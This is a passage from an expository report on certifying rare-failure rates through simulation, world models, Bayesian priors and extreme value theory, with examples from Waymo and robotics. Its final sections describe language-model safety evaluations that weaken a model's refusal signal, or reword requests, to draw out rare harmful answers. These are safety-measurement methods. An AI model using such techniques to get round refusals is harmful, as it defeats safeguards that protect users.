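Sharper formulas can lower this a good deal, but not below 3/n, for the same reason as in the proof with two worlds that look the same. Simulated trips don't count towards n, because the count has to show how often something new happens in reality, and how often it happens in a simulator depends on the simulator's design and training.

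Li and colleagues developed a sharper method for AI agents, which uses the betting approach and counts only failures of a new kind. The chance of such a failure cannot rise as testers see more kinds, so a limit that held earlier in the test still holds later. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, which they treated as the whole operational profile. A language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. New kinds kept appearing during the test, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that fewer than one future session in ten would contain a failure of an unseen kind. If no new kinds had appeared, thirty sessions would have been enough.

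The method also lets testers draw tasks from a different distribution, provided they know the ratio of each task's frequency in real use to its frequency in testing, and this ratio has an upper limit. A simulator fails this condition if it cannot produce a situation that occurs in real use, because the ratio for that situation is infinite.

Some of the real observations can come from vehicles other than the system under test. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, argue that simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to discover rare events, but lets ordinary vehicles drive many of them. This can save a lot of money, since a camera on a delivery van costs far less than an automated car with a safety driver. However, data from ordinary vehicles doesn't reveal situations that the automated car itself creates, such as a queue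 of impatient drivers behind a car that has stopped for no visible reason.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. A fleet will have seen "pedestrian in the road" thousands of times, but if a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is a separate kind, the fleet may have seen it once or never. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect on motion-sensor recordings of people walking, cycling and doing other everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of the movement raised it to 78. Each step increased the share of activity that fell into kinds with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. A tester therefore has to choose kinds fine enough that the system behaves similarly within each one,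 which is hard to judge for a neural network.

### Surprises that rarely repeat

Engineers usually respond to a surprise by fixing the system and adding the situation to the simulator. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that this may improve safety very slowly, because surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that kinds of surprise that are each extremely rare together make up a large share of the total.

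For example, suppose two fleets both meet a surprise once every 100,000 miles. One operates where there are only 10 kinds of surprise, and the other where there are 10,000. Each fleet drives three million miles, and its engineers perfectly fix every kind of surprise that it meets:

| | 10 kinds of surprise | 10,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
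| Surprises in three million miles | About 30 | About 30 |
| Kinds fixed | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Surprises after the fixes | One per 2 million miles | One per 100,300 miles |

If there are 10 kinds of surprise, the fixes remove 95% of the risk. If there are 10,000, they remove 0.3%, and removing 95% would take three billion miles of driving. Both fleets have had 30 surprises, so the count can't distinguish them. The Good–Turing estimate can, because it uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, which is likely to be one or two with 10 kinds and close to 30 with 10,000.

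Once engineers have encountered an unexpected situation, simulation speeds up the repair because they can test thousands of variations and check the fix overnight. But it doesn't help them discover the next unexpected situation any sooner. Koopman and colleagues add that a system debugged until it passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Testers call this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive repeated spraying.

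Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare driving situations is, and it surely differs between a motorway in Arizona and a market street in Naples. Li and colleagues note that, without looking at data, nobody can put a useful limit on the share of situations still unseen, since a sufficiently heavy tail could keep it close to 100% however long testing went on.

### How generated data thins the tail

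Rare situations can disappear from generated data. Suppose a kind of situation appears once in a set of n recordings, and a model learns its frequency, 1/n, perfectly. If a developer uses the model to generate n new examples, the chance that none of them shows that kind of situation is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. If the next model is trained only on those examples, neither it nor any model trained on its output can produce the missing kind. The chance that the kind has disappeared reaches 73% after five rounds of generation and training, and 84% after ten.

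Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process in 2024 and named it *model collapse*. They found that rare cases vanish first, while the output still looks normal, and that the output as a whole becomes less varied later. Besides sampling, collapse can result from a model too simple to represent the real distribution or from training that favours some patterns over others, and each generation adds its own errors to those it inherits. When they repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own output, it got steadily worse, but keeping 10% of the original data in every round greatly reduced the damage.

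Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether extra data still improves a model when the data comes from a generator. Ordinarily, a model improves as its training set grows, partly because a larger set contains more rare cases. If the generator leaves out the rarest cases, generating more data doesn't add them, so the improvement stops.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later pointed out that developers rarely throw away their real data. They showed that, in a simple regression model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If the data accumulate instead, and the original real data are kept, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value. Dohmatob's group then showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. These results are compatible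 because a bounded error can still be larger than the error with real data alone.

A developer who retrains a traffic simulator on fresh recordings should therefore not expect it to collapse. Generating more examples than the recordings contained also helps. With ten times as many, the chance of losing a kind of situation that was recorded only once drops from 37% to less than 0.01% in a single round. But this assumes that the model learned the right frequency to begin with. Average error is a poor guide to that, because a model can lose a one-in-a-million situation with almost no effect on the average.

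Filtering can also remove rare events. Many text generators discard the least likely continuations, and developers often remove generated scenes that look implausible. Crashes and bizarre objects are unlikely and look implausible, so a filter meant to improve realism may remove them. Mixing in real data protects against this loss, but only for the kinds of rare events that were recorded.

### Blind spots that the simulator and the system share

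A gap in the recordings causes a simulator to miss a larger share of failures if the developer uses the same recordings to train both the simulator and the system. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of rare situation, and the recordings contain 900 of them. The driving software fails in just nine of the recorded kinds (1%), because it was trained on them, but in 50 of the 100 unrecorded kinds. A simulator built from the same recordings can reproduce at most nine of these 59 failures, about 15%, and the real failure probability is about 6.6 times the simulated one.

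If the simulator came from a separate source that lacked a different, random 100 kinds, it would contain about 53 of the 59, or 90%. Both simulators cover 900 of the 1,000 kinds, so a test of coverage alone would rate them equally. The simulator built from shared recordings is much worse because its gaps coincide with the software's weaknesses. Testing a chatbot with a simulated user from the same family of models may have a similar problem.

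Recordings can also contain a situation but not the relevant action. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. A world model trained on driving logs learns what usually follows the actions the recorded drivers took. Human drivers seldom stop abruptly in the fast lane, so the logs provide little evidence of how the traffic behind would react. If the software under test makes that mistake, the model has to extrapolate. The result may still look natural, because the model has learned from other scenes what traffic looks like.

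Developers can reduce these shared gaps by training the simulator on data from other sources. Waymo (2026) gave this reason when it announced its World Model in February, noting that most driving simulators are trained only on road data their developers collected. The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the camera images and laser scans that its cars would record. Engineers can change the weather or traffic with a written instruction, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into the same kind of sensor data.

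The announcement included simulations of a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. By then, Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles, but some of these situations are almost impossible to record in useful numbers. A model trained on other people's videos of floods can depict a flood the fleet never encountered, which is an improvement over a model limited to the fleet's logs.

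The broader training does not by itself provide correct frequencies, because we can't infer how common elephants are on American roads from how often they appear in a video collection. Someone also has to think to request a scene with an elephant. If the fleet has never scanned a certain kind of scene, engineers have no real laser scan to compare with the generated one. Waymo published examples with its announcement, but no measurements of how often its software behaves the same way in generated and real scenes.

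### Failures that appeared only on the physical car

A simulator can include the right situation at the right frequency and still get the outcome wrong. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested this with a one-sixteenth-scale car and a digital copy of the car, its camera and its 11-metre track. In normal conditions, three types of neural network, steering by camera alone, all drove 50 laps without leaving the track, both in reality and in simulation.

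The researchers then disturbed the camera images as the cars drove. They used 19 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They also used *adversarial* patterns, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network steer the wrong way. Each combination ran for one lap in reality and one in simulation, making 642 laps in all:

| Disturbance | Laps in each environment | Passed in simulation | Passed in reality |
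|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Compression, pixelation and distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Excluding adversarial patterns, the simulated cars failed 69% of the laps and the real ones 72%. Comparing only these totals would make the simulator look more accurate than it was. Of the 86 simulated passes that the researchers followed up, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. The simulator underestimated failures from brightness and blur but overestimated those from adversarial patterns, perhaps because real camera noise disrupts a carefully calculated pattern.

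Part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the simulator. The researchers trained a separate network on images from each environment, so the real and simulated cars shared a design but ran different learned software. A company would normally want to test the same software in both. The disturbances were also much harsher than those in ordinary driving, which is why failures were so common.

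The simulation still helped to choose real tests. To get a rough measure of the network's uncertainty on each lap, Stocco and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it and measured how much its steering varied. Of the 86 laps that the network passed in simulation, they selected the 42 with higher uncertainty for real testing. Those 42 included 21 of the 25 real failures. The other four failures were among the 44 laps they would have skipped, so 9% of those laps failed.

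### Learned world models as test environments

Robot developers have adopted learned world models faster than most other developers, because building a conventional simulation of every cup, cloth and kitchen is slow. The world model generates an image, the robot's control program chooses a movement based on it, and the model then generates the next image.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a simulator by further training Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings. They used it to test eight versions of a control program for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately and predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. Distracting toys nearby mattered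 least, a different background mattered more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most.

The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot moved its gripper into a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team reproduced these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. World models can reveal such faults without endangering anyone, which is a strong reason to use them.

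However, the predicted success rates were too low. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the robot was handling something else, and it had particular trouble simulating contact between small objects. Each run lasted only eight seconds.

*DreamTrue* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. Earlier world models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed, which inflated success rates most where the true rates were low. Extra training cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1 and almost eliminated the overall bias, both measured against a conventional simulator. An error of seven points is small enough for choosing between two prototypes, but too large for verifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, which is about 70,000 times smaller than the error.

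*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement so far, a correlation of 0.983 between the real success rates of six robot control programs and the rates predicted by a world model, based on 90 matched sessions per program. But the correlation uses only each program's total, and the totals could match even if the model placed every failure in the wrong session. Pairing real sessions with simulated ones saves real trials only if the outcomes of individual sessions are correlated too. The researchers also gave the model the programs' sequences of movements, so the test didn't show whether a program would choose the same movements when reacting to generated images.

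*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in seven world models with those in a conventional simulator, which served as the reference. The world model that best predicted which control programs succeeded had a correlation with the reference of 0.60 for success rates, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which each program failed. When the researchers reran the reference simulator, the two correlations were 0.94 and 0.90, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

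Another test used 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes, chosen because their success rates in the reference differed sharply. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Over all 60 pairs, the models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons.

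Some of that result follows from how the researchers chose the pairs. In scenes selected for large changes, a model's errors are more likely to understate the change than overstate it. But repeated runs of the reference simulator reproduced the changes to within about two percentage points, while even the best world models were off by about 46 to 50 points on average. A world model that smooths over sharp changes can be accurate for most scenes and still miss small regions where the system fails, and a very reliable system may fail only in such regions.

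### Criteria for accepting a world model's results

Engineers have long had procedures for approving simulators, but those procedures assume a simulator whose equations they can inspect and compare with measurements. Oefinger and colleagues propose a set of levels for world models that generate new scenes. A model has to pass each level before the next:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
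|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different actions by the tested system lead to suitably different results |
| L2 | The model's reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it refuses scenes outside those conditions |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the tested system's |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality |

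A simulated pass would count as evidence of safety only at L4. The emphasis on actions makes sense because a test should show what happens after the system's own decisions. A model could generate flawless video of a car staying in its lane however the software steered.

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Vista's video was closer to real footage than Epona's by the usual measures, but Vista followed commands less accurately. When told to perform one of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop, Vista did so in 33% of 400 clips and Epona in 54%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Vista's path stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded one for an average of 1.6 seconds. Epona's did so for 3.2 seconds, in which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 85 metres. The comparison covers only two models, and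 newer ones may do much better, but it shows that realistic images don't guarantee realistic responses.

Neither model has passed L2, because the researchers measured only how long each one followed its commands. They didn't check the models' reactions against real physics or test whether the models could refuse unfamiliar scenes. They also say that no general method yet exists for recognizing such scenes, and that L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce.

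A simulator that refused scenes unlike its training data would avoid many errors. But many rare failures happen in such scenes, so the simulator could not certify the risk of those failures, and real trials would still have to measure it. L4's proposed evidence is a correlation between simulated and real performance, which can be high even when the simulator misses every rare failure.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

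Two recalls in 2026 show the kinds of failure that can remain after a great deal of driving. American manufacturers must report any safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood recall, which followed an incident on April 20. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because all of them could respond to such water on faster roads by slowing without stopping.

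The car's sensors detected possible danger, so the recall report suggests that the failure lay in the decision that followed. A simulator with perfect images of water could reproduce this failure only if it also placed the water on a suitable road and ran the same decision-making software. Waymo's February announcement included flooding among its scenes, but a flooded cul-de-sac differs from a flooded 40 mph road. Neither document includes details of which floods Waymo had tested in simulation or how its software had performed in them.

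The other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

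The failures in construction zones depended on details such as a closed ramp, a gap between cones or another hazard nearby. Construction zones are common, so testers who treated them as one kind of situation would have considered them very familiar. The 13 events happened on only three dates, so they were probably not independent trials.

After the flood, Waymo first used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This reduces the exposure, e, but doesn't change how the software behaves in a flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on May 6. For the construction zones, it changed the software, which reduces the conditional failure probability, c. The new version recognizes the zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may have entered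 one. By June 29, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had received it.

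## Prior knowledge and extrapolation beyond the trials

A developer with 100,000 failure-free real trials and a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶ has only a thirtieth of the trials needed. Two further methods might close part of that gap by substituting assumptions for the missing trials. Bayesian inference combines the trial results with what an assessor believed before testing began. Extreme value theory uses how close the trials came to failing to extrapolate to failures that nobody has seen.

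### Adding what was known before the test

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference gives the probability that a system meets the limit, but the assessor has to start with a probability distribution for p, called the *prior*. Each test result then shifts probability towards the values of p that made the result more likely.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, so many choose one that looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. That choice can determine the result when a test produces no failures, though it hardly matters when a test produces hundreds. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least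 favorable result for the system.

In the main example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's rate of fatal accidents is at most one hundredth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor has no view about how the other 10% of probability is distributed. The worst prior puts all of it just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. A short drive would rule out a car that killed someone every thousand miles. The worst prior also puts the whole 90% at exactly one hundredth of the human rate, the most dangerous value the assessor's belief allows.

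The calculation is easiest with odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), where ε is the goal and p is the limit to certify. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − ε)). If the prior confidence is θ, the number of miles needed is therefore

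n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles without a death needed to certify the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the same formula. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires. Starting with 90% confidence cuts the requirement by three quarters, but if the assessor should have been only 80% confident, the car needs to drive twice that reduced distance. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test miles.

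After a single death, however, the assessor with a 90% prior would need about 1.6 billion miles by the same method, compared with 435 million by the ordinary count. This is because the assessor in the example also believes that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The worst prior now puts the good car at that rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the car being good. If the assessor had chosen 10⁻¹² as the lowest possible rate, the requirement would be about 920 million miles, but nobody can measure either limit.

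The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified. Its basic version, for example, assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by letting the assessor state how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. For example, a log may count the failures of a car's safety monitor without recording whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger.

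### Turning trust in a simulator into a prior

Zhao and colleagues list simulation among the possible sources of prior confidence. The missed-failure inequality shows that, after a billion clean simulated runs, almost all the remaining doubt is about failures that the simulator misses, so the assessor has to believe that such failures are rare. If the assessor is 90% confident that the simulator misses a failure no more than once in ten million uses, certifying a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes about 830,000 clean real trials instead of three million.

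The assessor needs fewer real trials because of the 90% prior confidence, and more simulated runs would barely reduce the number further. At 95%, the assessor could certify the system without any real trials. The earlier two-world proof still applies, but this assessor has assumed in advance that World B is improbable.

Evidence from another setting can similarly raise confidence only up to a ceiling. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a new operating area. The assessor starts 80% confident that the vehicle meets its goal, and 90% confident that the new area is no worse than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻³ is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off because the ceiling depends on the assessor's beliefs.

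### Does a strong prior assume the conclusion?

The argument for using priors is that a system's design is evidence of how often it will fail. An emergency brake that reacts to any obstacle ahead can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, while a neural network that plans a route through traffic is not. If both have run 10,000 times without failing, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on their failure rates, although engineers would trust the brake more. A company that puts a car on public roads must also already believe that it is reasonably safe, and stating that belief as a number at least lets others challenge it.

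The objection is that the prior is a belief about the quantity the test was supposed to measure. The more the assessor assumes, the more serious this objection is. Showing by testing alone, at 90% confidence, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take about 21 billion miles without a death. In the example, the assessor assumes as much evidence as those 21 billion miles would provide in order to avoid 206 million miles of testing.

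The same problem arises with a more modest goal. If we are already 90% confident that the car has at most half the human fatality rate, we need only 137 million miles of testing, but establishing that belief by testing would take 422 million. In general, a 90% prior reduces the number of trials needed only if ε is below about three quarters of p, and establishing any such belief would take more than 3/p trials without a failure. So the prior confidence has to come from something other than trials, such as a proof about the software or the record of similar systems.

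Those records include serious flaws in systems that had gone through expensive development and checking. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control system on the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying priors strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars is an unsolved problem. Their method makes it safe to calculate with a belief that somebody can defend, which is useful for a simple safety monitor but much less useful for a driving network.

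### Building confidence in stages

An assessor with only moderate prior confidence can make a smaller claim. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how long a fleet can keep operating before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level, a period they call the *confidence horizon*. As the fleet operates safely, this period grows, and the operator can add vehicles.

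The only prior belief in the simplest version is the probability that the vehicle has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap. For everything else, the method again assumes the worst. The horizon is then a multiple of the safe operation so far:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 times past operation |
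| 50% | 0.2 times |
| 82% | 1 times |
| 92% | 5 times |
| About 95% | 100 times |

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior reason to favour any failure rate, a system that has completed a run without failure has only a 50% chance of completing another of the same length. An assessor who starts out 82% confident that the system has no fault can be 95% confident that it will repeat the run. To be equally confident about a run a hundred times as long, the assessor must start out almost 95% confident that there is no fault. Bishop and colleagues say that such long predictions depend mostly on the prior.

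A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If safe operation justifies five times as much future operation, two safe months justify another ten for a fleet of constant size. If vehicles instead join at a steady rate from the start, total operation grows with the square of time. The horizon then shrinks to √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period so far, so one safe year justifies roughly another year and a half.

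Bishop and colleagues also apply the method to cars on public roads, where nobody can be confident that a complex driving system has no faults. In their example, simulation, laboratory tests and track tests leave the assessor 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. They chose a modest 80% partly because of doubts about how realistic simulations are. For 90% confidence of no mishap, a period of safe driving supports three times as much further driving. One car that drives safely for a month therefore justifies three cars in the second month, and their safe driving justifies nine in the third. After the third month, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or about 4.3 months for nine cars.

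Aviation offers a precedent for extrapolating beyond the trials. An aircraft might make about a thousand test flights before certification, but Airbus A320s had flown more than 62 million flights by 2014. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that the tests, together with confidence in how engineers developed the software, need to justify only the first six months of operation, when the fleet is small. The flights in those months then help to justify the next six, when the fleet is larger.

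The drawback is that gathering the evidence puts passengers and other road users at risk. If the assessor is right to be 80% confident, there is a 20% chance that the system is worse than hoped, which the public would discover through an accident. Keeping the risk of each stage at 10% limits how fast the fleet is exposed to that possibility but doesn't remove it. The calculation also requires the vehicle and its use to stay the same, or evidence that every change was for the better. After a single mishap, all the accumulated confidence is lost. Bishop and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to contain risk during early deployment, not as proof that a car meets a limit of 10⁻⁸ over its whole life.

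### From near misses to crashes

The methods so far count each trial only as a pass or a failure. A car that stops two centimetres from a pedestrian and one that stops 20 metres away both pass, though the first result is more worrying. *Extreme value theory* takes into account how close each trial came to failure. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records.

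Traffic researchers often measure *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. They pick a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and study only the encounters that fall below it. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which extreme values pass a high threshold follow a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. If the threshold is s seconds, the chance that an encounter below it ends in a crash is

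R = (1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the observed near misses. Multiplying R by the number of such encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes, even if no crash has been observed.

The estimated chance that a near miss becomes a crash depends heavily on the shape ξ. With s = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.7% for ξ = 0.1, 0.67% for ξ = 0, 0.1% for ξ = −0.1, and exactly zero for ξ = −0.2. A few dozen near misses can easily leave ξ uncertain by that much.

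In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) applied the method to simulated traffic. They modelled the morning peak hour at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, five times each, using two simulators. In one, the drivers followed simple rules. The other was a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They predicted yearly crashes from the simulated near misses and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023.

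Predictions from the trained network's near misses were consistent with the police records. The rule-based simulator gave no meaningful prediction, probably because nobody had tuned its drivers to those junctions. More surprisingly, the number of crashes the trained network simulated was a poor predictor of the real number. Its training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. For this simulator, extrapolating from events it reproduces well worked better than counting the rare events it generated.

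Five junctions are a small sample, and police records give only a rough measure of crash risk. A junction with six crashes in three years could have a true rate between about 0.7 and 4.4 a year, so a prediction can be wrong by a factor of two and still agree with the records. The drivers were also human. Recordings from automated cars now supply large numbers of real near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that estimated crash risk from such near misses on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

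### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

For a chatbot, the probability that a question produces a harmful answer is a graded measure of risk, as time to collision is for a car. The same question can produce a different answer each time, so even a question that the model refuses a hundred times in a row may have a small probability of a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call this probability the question's *elicitation probability*. They used the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among far more questions.

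They first convert each elicitation probability, p, to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The line comes from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n questions,

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

which converts back to a probability as p = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

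The extrapolation assumes that ln p, where p is the riskiest question's elicitation probability, shrinks by the same factor every time the number of questions grows tenfold. If the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, that factor is 1.5. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷ for 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹·⁸, or nearly 2%, for 100,000.

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write as many as 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each question, they computed how likely four Anthropic models from 2024 were to give one particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted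 a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues' forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. They understated the risk 34% of the time, while the bell curve method understated it 72% of the time.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, although 72% were within one order. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. The average error fell with larger tests, from about 2.0 orders with 100 questions to 1.3 with 1,000. When the researchers forecast how many questions would usually draw out a dangerous keyword, the error was about 0.8 orders, or a factor of six.

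They also tried a more realistic measure, sampling whole answers from a model repeatedly and checking for the keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half just 75% of the time. These are good results for a developer deciding which risks to investigate, but a certificate needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and the method gives a best guess without a margin of error.

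### Rare answers to a single question

Jones and colleagues mostly tracked one fixed sentence because sampling enough complete answers took too much computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the sampling needed to measure the chance of any harmful answer. They weaken the internal signal that makes a model refuse, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This is importance sampling, but unlike in the traffic examples, the weights can be calculated rather than assumed, because a language model computes the probability of every word it writes. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

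A single answer reveals little about a model's risk of giving harmful ones. Researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times. Wording also affected the risk. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The researchers' comparison runs had only 10,000 samples per request, so plain sampling can't confirm the lower figure.

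Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, the requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, split at random, so practically every original had versions in both groups. The test shows the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but the second group contained almost no new kinds of request.

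### When the extremes have a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses and arise in the same way. Suppose a car comes within a second of a collision on one trip in 100, and each tenth of a second closer is five times rarer. Extending this trend to zero seconds predicts a crash on about one trip in a billion. But if, on one trip in a million, the camera also fails to register a stopped lorry and the car drives into it without braking, the true crash rate is about a thousand times the forecast. A test of 100,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case every near miss comes from late braking and fits the trend.

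Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where forecasts failed for language models. They took real users' messages marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method understated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast of the highest risk among 2,050 messages, based on 250 others, was too low by a factor of about 63.

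They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the last observed score, which isn't true of many common distributions. The second is that the test includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores in use. If a kind is common enough to appear among a billion questions but too rare to appear among a thousand, the line is fitted only to the other kinds. If scores on common inputs have little relation to scores on rare ones, no method can predict the rare scores from the common inputs alone.

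Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly make a forecast from a small set of inputs, compare it with the result on a much larger set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold in a simple maze with rare traps. The highest risks also fell. The larger set still has to contain the rare inputs, so someone must first collect or imagine them.

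### Checking a forecast

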